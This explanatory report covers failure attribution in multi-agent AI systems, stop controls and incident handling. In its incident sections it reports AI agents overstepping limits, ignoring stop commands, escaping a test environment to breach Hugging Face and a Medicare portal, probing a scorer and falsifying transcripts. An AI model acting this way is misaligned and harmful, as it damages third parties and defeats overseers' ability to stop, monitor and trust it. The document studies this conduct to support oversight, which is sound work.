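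To confirm the diagnosis, the firm checks that the error rate on the large model's route falls back to 5% while the other route's rate stays the same. The agent gets about 133 hard cases in two days, so the manager should see about 7 errors rather than 27. The engineer then puts the line back in a test copy and checks that the errors return. Somebody should also read a new trace to check that the old instructions are in use. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who claimed that the brevity instructions were still in Claude Code after Anthropic announced their removal.

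If changing the model had fixed the problem, the retailer and the firm could not have traced the fault any further by themselves. They could have sent the developer the times and response IDs of the failed cases, along with evidence that their own instructions and harness had not changed. They would have had much stronger evidence of a decline if the firm had already been running a fixed set of cases every day. Anthropic notes in its guidance on evaluating agents that teams without such tests wait for complaints and can't tell a real decline from noise.

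### When there is no single cause

OpenAI carried out a similar search in October 2025, after users complained about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the team linked user feedback to the exact hardware that had handled each conversation, moved all OpenAI staff to the public setup and removed more than 60 switches for optional features. The team then tested successive versions of the program, changes to the instructions and each type of hardware separately.

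The team found several small faults but no large one that would explain a steady decline. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, so OpenAI stopped using it. Repeatedly condensing a long conversation made the model less accurate. A bug in how the software restricted the model's output made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also ruled out other possible causes, including two stray blank lines around the tool descriptions that had no effect.

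The search may have missed a fault in a security step that ran whenever Codex started. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the user johnzfitch, says this step had been causing problems since version 0.43, released on 1 October. johnzfitch reported the cause in January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI then fixed it. The account comes from the person who claims the discovery, so it may overstate the fault's importance. But OpenAI had tested every version from 0.40 onwards without noticing a problem, which suggests that its test machines did not reproduce the conditions on some users' computers.

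Sometimes several components cause a fault together. Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. This happened most often when users gave Codex full access and ran it without a sandbox, which would have confined it to part of the computer. The model tried to redefine the location of the home folder for temporary use, then deleted the real one by mistake.

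Either a more careful model or a sandbox would prevent the deletion in a replay of this case, so replays don't identify a single cause. The team has to decide which component to repair. A sandbox is the better first choice because it also limits the damage from mistakes that nobody has seen yet, while a better model may still make a different mistake.

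## Finding the agent and the step behind a failed run

Replaying saved cases can identify the component to repair, but one run may contain dozens of steps, and an engineer still has to decide which to correct. Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a run to fail. Researchers usually study systems in which agents act one at a time, so every step belongs to exactly one agent.

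Suppose the software firm rebuilds the refund agent as three agents that look up records, check claims and send payments. A customer asks for a refund on a cracked blender, and the run goes like this:

1. The lookup agent misreads the customer number and opens a stranger's account.
2. The checking agent skips the comparison between the name on the claim and the name on the account, which could have caught the mistake.
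3. The payment agent sends $200 to the stranger, and the retailer can't get it back.

All three agents contributed, and different definitions of failure attribution select different ones.

### The step to repair and the point of no return

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a step in a failed run a decisive error if correcting it would have made the run succeed. Their test keeps everything before the step, replaces the wrong action with a correct one and lets the later steps change accordingly. If several steps pass the test, they choose the earliest. Here the decisive error is step 1, because the money would have gone to the right customer if the lookup agent had read the number correctly.

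In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead look for the earliest step after which every possible continuation of the run fails. After step 1, the checking agent could still have compared the names. After step 2, the payment agent could have noticed the mismatch, or an employee could have stopped the transfer. After step 3, nobody could bring the money back, so the answer is step 3.

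An engineer who wants to prevent the mistake should start with step 1. Someone designing oversight also needs to know about step 3, because a person could have intervened at any time before it. If each transfer waits an hour, as in the retailer's plan, the failure becomes inevitable only when the hour ends, but step 1 is still the one to repair.

Chen and colleagues also give an example that would point to step 2. If an agent invents a fact and a verifier whose job is to catch such errors misses it, they attribute the failure to the verifier. Their formula doesn't quite match this, because it treats the run as salvageable as long as any later agent could prevent the failure, even one with no duty to check. An investigator whose tool returns "checking agent, step 2" therefore needs to know which rule the tool's developers applied.

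### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues created the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models can find the agent and the step behind a failed run. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on real-world research questions. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system with five specialised agents, and some of those runs exceed 100 steps.

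Three experts labelled the runs. Each took a third of the logs, named the responsible agent and the decisive step, and explained the mistake. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, discussed those cases until everyone agreed, then checked one another's work. This took about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per run.

The researchers then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, search the logs in three ways. In the first, it read the whole log at once and named an agent and a step. In the second, it read step by step and stopped at the first mistake it found. In the third, it did a binary search, judging which half of the log contained the mistake and repeating this until one step remained.

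| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Each figure is an average over four settings: generated and hand-built systems, each with and without the right answer to the question supplied. No single method achieved both of the benchmark's best results, 53.5% and 14.2%, though people often quote them together. Reading the whole log was the best way to find the agent but did worse than guessing at finding the step.

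All three methods did worse on long logs, and in runs of 93 to 130 steps they found almost none of the decisive steps. They were better at finding a step's approximate location. The whole-log method came within five steps of the labeled step in 43% of the hand-built system's runs.

Some of the poor performance was due to the prompt. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) numbered the steps in the log and reminded the model of the instructions the human experts had followed. With those changes, GPT-4o's step accuracy on the hand-built system rose from 6% to 24%.

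### What fuller traces add

The Who&When logs contain what each agent produced but not the full input it received. In the refund run, such a log would show that the lookup agent opened the wrong account, but not whether the agent misread the number or the harness gave it the wrong one. Chen and colleagues estimate that developers can't reliably find the cause from these logs in at least 21% of the benchmark's cases.

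The TraceElephant benchmark contains 220 failed runs by three systems, one of them a coding agent. Its traces include each agent's inputs, along with the system's configuration and design. The researchers tested a diagnosis method that uses a model that can open individual steps of the trace as needed. They then removed parts of the information and tested the method again to measure how much those parts help.

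| What the model could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Everything | 66% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues report that step accuracy improved by 76%, a relative gain equivalent to 13 percentage points. The inputs helped more than the configuration, but having both helped most, probably because a model needs to know an agent's job to judge what the agent did with its input.

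Access to a running copy of the system added less. The method proposed up to three suspect steps, intervened at each one in a replay and checked whether the next three steps improved. This raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%, about seven more correct answers in 220 runs.

Accuracy also depended on when the error occurred. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 52% of decisive steps in the last third of a run but only 8% of those in the first third. An early planning mistake may have no visible effect until much later. The misread customer number could be just as hard to find if 50 steps separated it from the payment.

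### Following an error through the run

If an agent opens the wrong account, every later step that uses it looks wrong too. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the original error from its later symptoms. Their method starts where the failure became visible and works backwards through the steps that supplied the information. It then moves forwards, marking where an error entered, where agents passed it on and where it was corrected. A separate search looks for loops in which agents keep repeating something that doesn't work. Each search contributes at most two possible causes, and a model judges which repair would have made the run succeed.

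Without the right answers supplied, this method found the labelled step in 32.8% of the hand-built system's runs in Who&When and 50.0% of the generated systems' runs. When a model instead picked the suspects directly from the log, with the same final judgement stage, accuracy fell to 19.0% and 29.4%, so tracing how errors spread made a large difference. These results used GPT-4o. With three other models, the method scored between 25% and 29% on the hand-built system and about 40% on the generated systems. Liao and colleagues call the last stage "counterfactual verification", but it reruns nothing and relies only on a model's opinion.

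*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses ordinary software for most of the tracing. The software starts from the final result and follows the handoffs between agents and any distinctive numbers and names that reappear. In the refund run, the stranger's account number would link the payment to the lookup. A model then reads the linked steps in detail and a short overview of everything else.

Luo and colleagues also reran ten earlier methods on Who&When under the same conditions, with the right answers supplied. Their method found 46.7% of the labelled steps and the runner-up found 44.6%, a difference of only four runs out of 184. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable model, their method found 46.2%, so the better model did not help much.

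Even so, the best accuracy has more than doubled since 2025, when the original step-by-step method, given the right answers, found about 20% of the labelled steps across the same 184 runs. The best method still picks a different step from the experts more than half the time.

Published scores can also depend heavily on the test conditions. In their comparison, Liao and colleagues list CHIEF, a method that turns logs into causal graphs, at 29.3% on the hand-built system and 45.6% on the generated ones. When Luo and colleagues reran CHIEF with other models, it scored 10% to 14% on the hand-built system and 37% to 41% on the generated ones, even though it had the right answers, which usually help. They did not rerun the method of Liao and colleagues, so it's unclear which of the two methods is better.

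Results on other collections of runs can't be ranked against these. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a dedicated model that found 63.3% of the steps and 81.0% of the agents behind failures in the TracerTraj dataset. On the same dataset, whole-log prompting found 20.5% of the steps and the best earlier method found 52.7%, so the specialised training seems to help on runs of that kind. On LongRCA, whose 1,140 runs average 156 steps, Luo and colleagues found 23.6% of the decisive steps without access to the right answers.

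### Disputed labels

"Accuracy" in these tests means agreement with the experts, who may have been wrong. Ma and colleagues re-examined 29 Who&When cases and judged the label uncertain in 14. In seven of these, they found no clear error at the labelled step. Nine involved several separate attempts at the task, each with its own mistake. In five, the problem lay between agents; for example, one agent told another to click a button that didn't exist, and the second clicked something unrelated.

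GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones. A tool can therefore get a low score for a sensible answer, and it could also get a high score by learning the labellers' habits. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, cite a study in which always choosing the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests.

Some researchers now look for several causes of a failed run rather than one. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) labels a set of contributing steps, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) asks annotators to mark every incorrect action. These labels are more useful to a firm that wants to repair both the misread number and the skipped check, but they still take expert time. Because labels for individual steps are costly and often ambiguous, *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents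 Go Wrong?* (2026) explores learning from failed runs without them.

### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

Canale and Soulis don't use labels. They built a simulated back office for an online retailer, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. When an agent fails, another model reads the log and proposes one replacement action at one step. The software restores the shop to its state just before that step, carries out the new action and lets the original agent continue. It repeats this process five times with the new action and five times with the agent's original action as a control.

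The score is the success rate with the correction minus the success rate with the original action, to account for reruns that succeed by chance. If four of five runs with the correction succeed and one of five runs with the original action does, the correction scores 80 − 20 = 60 percentage points.

On 62 failures, the best of 13 models scored 51.3 points. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably, and every model failed to repair the same five failures. Canale and Soulis chose failures that small models made consistently, so the result may not apply to rare mistakes by stronger agents.

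They also tested whether models could prevent failures during a run. A supervising model saw each irreversible action before the agent took it and could replace one action per run. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at explaining failures afterwards but the worst of five live supervisors, and it scored 14.5 points lower when supervising the same runs. The retailer therefore shouldn't assume that a tool that analyses logs well can also decide which payments to stop.

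The simulated shop is deterministic, and the software checks that every restored observation matches the original exactly. A real shop is harder to restore because the stranger may have closed the account, a delivery record may have changed, or the model may choose another tool. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines this problem, including the effects of randomness and of hidden state (conditions the log doesn't record). If the replay diverges from the original run before the corrected step, its success is poor evidence that the correction worked.

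Ma and colleagues tested suspected errors by editing an agent's instructions or plan and rerunning the system. The edits made 18% of failed attempts succeed on one set of questions and 28% on another. The reruns confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the suspected errors and left the rest undecided. Any of several edits could sometimes fix the same run, which is another reason to be wary of a tool that identifies only one step.

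### When several faults combine

Either reading the number correctly or running the skipped check would have prevented the payment to the stranger. A tool that reports only the earliest decisive step will report the misread number, and the firm might then fix that error without restoring the check, which could also catch other mistakes.

In other runs, any one of several faults is enough to cause the failure. Suppose the lookup agent opens a stranger's account and the checking agent overlooks a $50 discount, so the retailer pays the stranger $200 instead of paying the customer $150. Correcting only the account would overpay the customer by $50, and correcting only the amount would still send $150 to the stranger. The payment is wrong either way, so a test that corrects one step at a time will find no decisive error.

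The definition used for Who&When can hide this problem, because it adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". On that reading, correcting the account would also fix the amount, so the tool would attribute the whole failure to the lookup agent.

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a measure for such cases in 2004. A fault's degree of responsibility is

1 ÷ (*k* + 1)

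where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before this fault alone decides the outcome. They illustrate it with voting. If a candidate wins 11–0, five votes would have to change before any one supporter's vote was decisive, so each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every supporter's vote is already decisive and each has a degree of 1.

For the wrong account, *k* is 1, because the engineer has to correct the amount before whether the payment is right depends on the account alone. The wrong account's degree of responsibility is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 1/2. The wrong amount also has a degree of 1/2. For the misread number and the skipped check, *k* is 0, so each has a degree of 1.

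| What the engineer corrects | Wrong account and wrong amount | Misread number and skipped check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Fails | Fails |
| Only the first fault | Fails | Succeeds |
| Only the second fault | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both faults | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Degree of responsibility of each | 1/2 | 1 |

A degree below 1 means fixing this fault alone would not have saved the run. The degrees aren't shares of the blame or of the $200, which is why they can add up to 2 in the right-hand column.

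*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) divides the credit differently. It reruns a step many times, measures how the range of outcomes changes and uses Shapley values where steps interact. A fault's Shapley value is the average effect of correcting it, taken over every possible order of corrections. These values add up to the whole effect, but they would give each fault exactly half in both columns of the table, so they would not show the engineer whether one repair is enough.

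Working out *k* can take many reruns. Two suspected faults have four combinations of corrections, and ten have 1,024. Each combination needs several attempts because model outputs vary from run to run. It is usually practical to test corrections for the most likely faults one at a time and try pairs only if no single correction works.

### Testing what the tool suggests

An investigator should treat an automated attribution as a lead. Nobody has shown that the best Who&When result carries over to refunds. Even if it did, a firm that repaired whichever step the tool flagged would choose a different step from the experts 53% of the time.

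Suppose a tool identifies step 1 of the original refund run as the source of the failure. The engineer restores the run to just before that step, with payments in test mode, and replaces the misread number with the one in the customer's message. The agents then continue on their own. The correction should contain only information that the lookup agent could have had at the time. If the engineer instead wrote "do not pay this person", the agents would probably avoid the wrong payment wherever the original error was, so the result would be weak evidence about step 1. Canale and Soulis prevent such hints by deleting free-text explanations from the replacement action.

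The engineer should run the corrected and original versions the same number of times. If all five corrected runs succeed and all five originals fail, chance is an unlikely explanation. If the correction had no effect, all five successes would fall in the corrected group only once in 252 times. If only three corrected runs succeed and no original does, the probability is about 8%, so the engineer should run both versions more times.

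If the correction doesn't help, the engineer should first check that the agents used the new number. If they did, the tool may have chosen the wrong step, or a second fault may be enough to cause the failure by itself. The next test is to correct another suspected step alone, and then both steps together.

A successful rerun shows that changing this step can prevent this failure, but the best permanent repair may be elsewhere. For example, the firm could improve how the lookup agent reads customer numbers, but a line of code that compares the names before every payment would also catch wrong numbers from other sources. To choose between them, the engineer needs to test both repairs on other saved cases. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested whether their attributions lead to effective repairs.

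Attributions may be more useful when totalled over many runs. In the hand-built system's runs, all three of the original methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. The retailer could run a tool on a month's 340 errors to decide which agent to examine first. It should still rerun a sample of them to check the attributions, because a tool that tends to select the payment agent would give that agent a high total even if it caused few of the errors.

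A confirmed attribution also doesn't establish that a person was at fault, which depends on what they knew and could do. "Checking agent, step 2" identifies software that skipped a comparison. It may have done so because nobody told it to compare names, because the harness removed the instruction to save space, or because the model didn't follow the instruction. The investigator should record the attribution as a hypothesis, with the correction tested and the results of both sets of reruns, and then find out which explanation is true.

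## Stopping a system and accounting for an incident

Finding the cause of a fault can take days, and the system may do more damage in the meantime. Somebody has to be able to stop it before the cause is known, and asking the model to stop may not work.

### The email agent that kept going

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, gave an agent access to her email. She ran it with OpenClaw, software for running autonomous agents, on a Mac mini at home. Her instruction, as quoted by Huang, was to suggest what to archive or delete but "don't take action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages anyway. From her phone, she told it more than once to stop, but it carried on until she reached the computer and ended the process.

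Goldman (2026) reports that the same workflow had run safely for weeks in a test inbox, and that Yue called the episode a "rookie mistake". Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails.

According to the database, the agent lost her original instruction when the harness compacted a long conversation. A small test inbox might never fill the context enough to trigger compaction. Compaction explains why the agent stopped asking for permission, but not why it didn't stop when she sent later messages. The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have received them and continued. Either way, her stop command relied on the software that was already failing. Ending the process worked because the operating system could do it regardless of the model's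 output.

### What a working stop needs

The stop control has to be outside the model. When the refund agent's manager presses "stop", the harness should start no new cases and the payment tool should refuse every transfer. The stop must also apply to work in progress. The agent gets about 14 requests an hour and each transfer waits an hour, so up to 14 payments may be waiting when the manager presses the button. If the button halts only the model, as much as $2,800 could still be paid out.

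Someone with authority to use the control must be able to reach it. Yue had the authority, but the control was on a computer in another place. An employee on the night shift may have the control on the screen but no permission to use it. For every hour the agent runs, the retailer should name a person who can use the control without a manager's approval.

Stopping the harness leaves the payment credential valid. A second copy of the agent, or a scheduled job that retries failed payments, could still use it. The firm should therefore be able to revoke the credential at the payment provider, along with any key that can issue new ones.

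Finally, the system needs a known state to return to. For the refund agent, this means the last tested versions of the instructions, router and models, plus a list of payments sent, payments waiting and cases half finished. Without that list, a restarted agent may pay people twice.

The firm can test all of this by running 20 invented cases with payments in test mode and pressing the stop button halfway through. The stop has failed if the tool would have sent any payment after that.

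### How OpenAI stopped its agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident records in detail when the company stopped the tests and when it let them continue.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders found that agents in a test called ExploitGym were causing it by leaving one another messages on an internal package server. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the server failed, responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. But the incident response leaders did not yet know about the agents' message board or how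 significant it was.

OpenAI brought a rebuilt server online on 6 July and resumed the cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The rebuild had not made the server safe, and on 8 July agents used it to reach the internet through a different weakness.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) presents this record as a series of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded earlier to some of the early signals. The first decision was probably the hardest, because strange network activity is less surprising in a test of hacking skills than almost anywhere else. The restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders knew that agents had taken over a server.

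Another alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the active tests at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company had blocked all new ExploitGym runs by the next day. On 23 July it reported that everything using the same family of models had been shut down, but it later found a little-used version still running and shut that down on 29 July. Stopping a system completely requires a full list of what is running. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests by workload, agent type or task.

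OpenAI also now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause an activity if its monitoring system pages them and they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company estimates that this monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach, but it made that estimate after it knew what to look for.

A 30-minute limit would suit the refund agent when the suspected fault is severe. Suppose employees can handle cases by hand for $4 each, with about as many errors as the agent normally makes. If the fault would send every $200 refund to the wrong person, stopping the agent is cheaper whenever the chance that the fault is real exceeds 4 ÷ 200, or 2%. A suspected rise in the error rate from 3.4% to 6.4% would cost only another $6 a case, so the manager would have to be about 67% sure the rise was real before stopping the agent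 saved money. Lowering the payment cap or restoring the previous version would be a better first response to this smaller fault.

### Four incidents compared

In three other cases from 2026, AI agents gained access to outside organisations' systems. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributed the breaches to misconfigured evaluations. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, its testing partner. In the third case, an OpenAI agent accessed a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation.

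| Case | When it happened | Who noticed or disclosed it | When others learned of it | What the parties blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face noticed the attack. OpenAI connected it with its agents on 20 July. | OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July | Test environment, impossible tasks, model training |
| OpenAI and Medicare | 18 June (19 June in Australia) | OpenAI, by 12 August | OpenAI emailed the agency on 10 September | Unintended actions by the model, and an old portal |
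| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | Anthropic disclosed it | Public disclosure on 30 July | Test environment |
| Meta's test | During testing | CNN reported it | CNN's report in August | Test environment set up by Irregular |

### Misconfigured environment or disobedient model?

An investigator can check whether "the environment was misconfigured" and "the model exceeded its task" are really competing explanations by asking, for each problem, whether correcting it alone would have prevented the harm.

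In the Hugging Face case, the agents would have stayed off the internet if either the environment had been properly sealed or they had given up when a task had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of the tasks were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. OpenAI also found that it had rewarded similar shortcuts during training.

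Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, describe agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway, which a bad test setup alone can't explain.

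OpenAI had tested the models without its production harness, instructions and other safeguards to measure their full abilities. In preliminary experiments after the incident, it found that the harness and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

Each explanation calls for a different repair, and OpenAI is both sealing the environment and retraining the model. Sealing the environment works immediately but protects only the tests that run inside it. Retraining could help wherever people use the model, though nobody can be sure how well it will work in a new situation.

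The Medicare agent was researching public spending on medicine when the portal refused it certain information, and it found a way around the refusal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* describes the portal as a dated system whose data the government wants to move to a better-protected site. The portal's weak security made the access possible, but its owner had never agreed to be part of a test. The government therefore needs to repair the portal, and OpenAI needs to restrict what its test agents can do on other people's websites and train them to accept a refusal.

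Anthropic and Meta have explained how a test could reach a real company, but their explanations don't settle whether the model exceeded its task. That depends on what the model was told to attack. If somebody entered a real company's address as the target by mistake, the model may have done what its instructions required, and the repair is to check the list of targets. If the model left its assigned target, the developer also has to work on the model. An investigator could find out which happened by rerunning the test in a sealed copy of the test environment that includes a decoy system outside the task. If the model attacks the decoy, it would still be a problem after Irregular, or anyone else, corrected the configuration.

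### Telling the people affected

In the Medicare case, notification went badly wrong. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages that the Australian government released in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the access by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, during a review of past agent runs. OpenAI told no one in Australia for another 29 days, then emailed a mailbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public.

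The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September. Nobody noticed it until a daily check the following afternoon, almost 36 hours later. The agency confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking is reasonable before telling a government that it has been hacked, but OpenAI could have sent a warning in August and labelled it preliminary. Services Australia had records of its own system that OpenAI lacked, and it took four days after reading the email to confirm the weakness. OpenAI later apologised and set up an Australian task force, as The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026)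 reports.

Early contact between the companies helped in the Hugging Face case. Hugging Face had cut off the attackers on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again about credentials it had found in its own investigation. Hugging Face recognised two of them, and the companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

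An incident notice should go to a named person who confirms receipt, and include the time of the event, the systems involved and what the sender still doesn't know. The recipient has duties as well. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the access.

Australia may soon require faster reports. In November, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This creates no duty yet and has no start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing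 to notify it "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The government has not published the full review.

### What later findings changed

In September, Australia's deputy prime minister said that the agent's contact with three other public websites appeared to be "entirely normal". But the documents released in November show that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of those sites, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's, before it turned to the Medicare portal.

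The companies in the Hugging Face case also revised their descriptions of the incident, and Dubach lists several changes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services, and later clarified that incidents involving Irregular and the UK's AI Security Institute were separate. Hugging Face softened a statement about answer keys. Dubach argues that such corrections are not a sign of failure if they are dated, because readers can then see what each company knew and when.

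The reason for the attack is disputed, and it affects the repair. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, since they could already produce the answers but wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got them. If that's right, hiding the answers better would not have removed the reason for the attack.

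The independent investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and had to let OpenAI redact non-public information. OpenAI's response and planned repairs were outside their scope, so no independent party has confirmed that the repairs will work. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to cover whether the repairs work, which safeguards were in force, and what training may have encouraged the behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests a narrower early one to establish the basic facts.

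### The order of work after an incident

Suppose the retailer's payment service is slow one night. The harness gets no confirmation in time and sends the payments again, so 40 customers each receive $200 twice. The retailer has lost $8,000 by the time an employee notices.

The employee stops the agent, freezes the waiting transfers and has the firm revoke the payment credential. Before anyone restarts or rebuilds the system, the engineer copies the traces, the queue of unfinished cases and the versions in use. The retailer should also request the payment provider's records, because the agent had no way to alter them. Wijk and colleagues examined transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, on a small scale. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but the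 retailer does not need to resolve this if it has a log the agent could not reach.

Hugging Face rebuilt a timeline of about 17,600 events from its logs. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the company had to run a model on its own hardware to do this, because the safeguards on commercial models didn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A company planning to use a model for this work should check beforehand that the model won't refuse.

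The retailer then notifies the 40 customers, the firm and the payment provider. It can do this on the first morning, before it knows the cause. A customer who sees $400 arrive needs to know that the second payment was a mistake and how to return it.

Next, the engineer looks for causes at every layer, even after finding one that seems sufficient. The retailer assigns each correction to someone with the power to make it.

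| Layer | Finding | Who can correct it | Check before a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment service | Confirmations arrived late | The payment provider | The firm simulates a late confirmation |
| Harness | It repeated payments without checking the ledger | The firm's lead engineer | The simulated delay produces one payment |
| Permissions | The cap per order ignored unconfirmed payments | The lead engineer, with the finance manager's approval | A second payment on the same order fails |
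| Model | It proposed a payment that was already pending | The lead engineer for the instructions, the developer for the model | The 40 saved cases produce no second proposal |
| Monitoring | Nobody received an alert | The customer-service manager | A test alert reaches the person on duty |

The retailer can't make the payment provider faster, so it shouldn't wait for that correction. The ledger check or the cap alone would have prevented the loss, but the retailer needs both in case one fails.

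### Who may authorise a restart

One employee should be able to stop the refund agent, but restarting it should require more than one person, because the people who know the system best are often under the most pressure to get it running again. The lead engineer can report that the checks passed, and the customer-service manager can confirm that staff are ready to handle exceptions. The director who owns the system should then decide whether to restart it and record what remains unexplained.

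OpenAI plans to clarify who may pause an activity and who may approve restarting it, which suggests that this was not clear enough in July. It now approves restarts one workload at a time, with monitoring and restricted network access, and did not automatically clear even its lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

The retailer could also restart in stages. The agent might first look up records and propose refunds while employees send the money, then pay claims under $50 by itself, and return to its normal limits after a week. A week without incidents would be weak evidence that the fault was gone, because the payment service might not have been slow that week, so the simulated delay is a better test. The director should also decide in advance what would stop the agent again, such as a single order with two payments, so that the employee on duty at night can stop it without having to argue for the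 decision.
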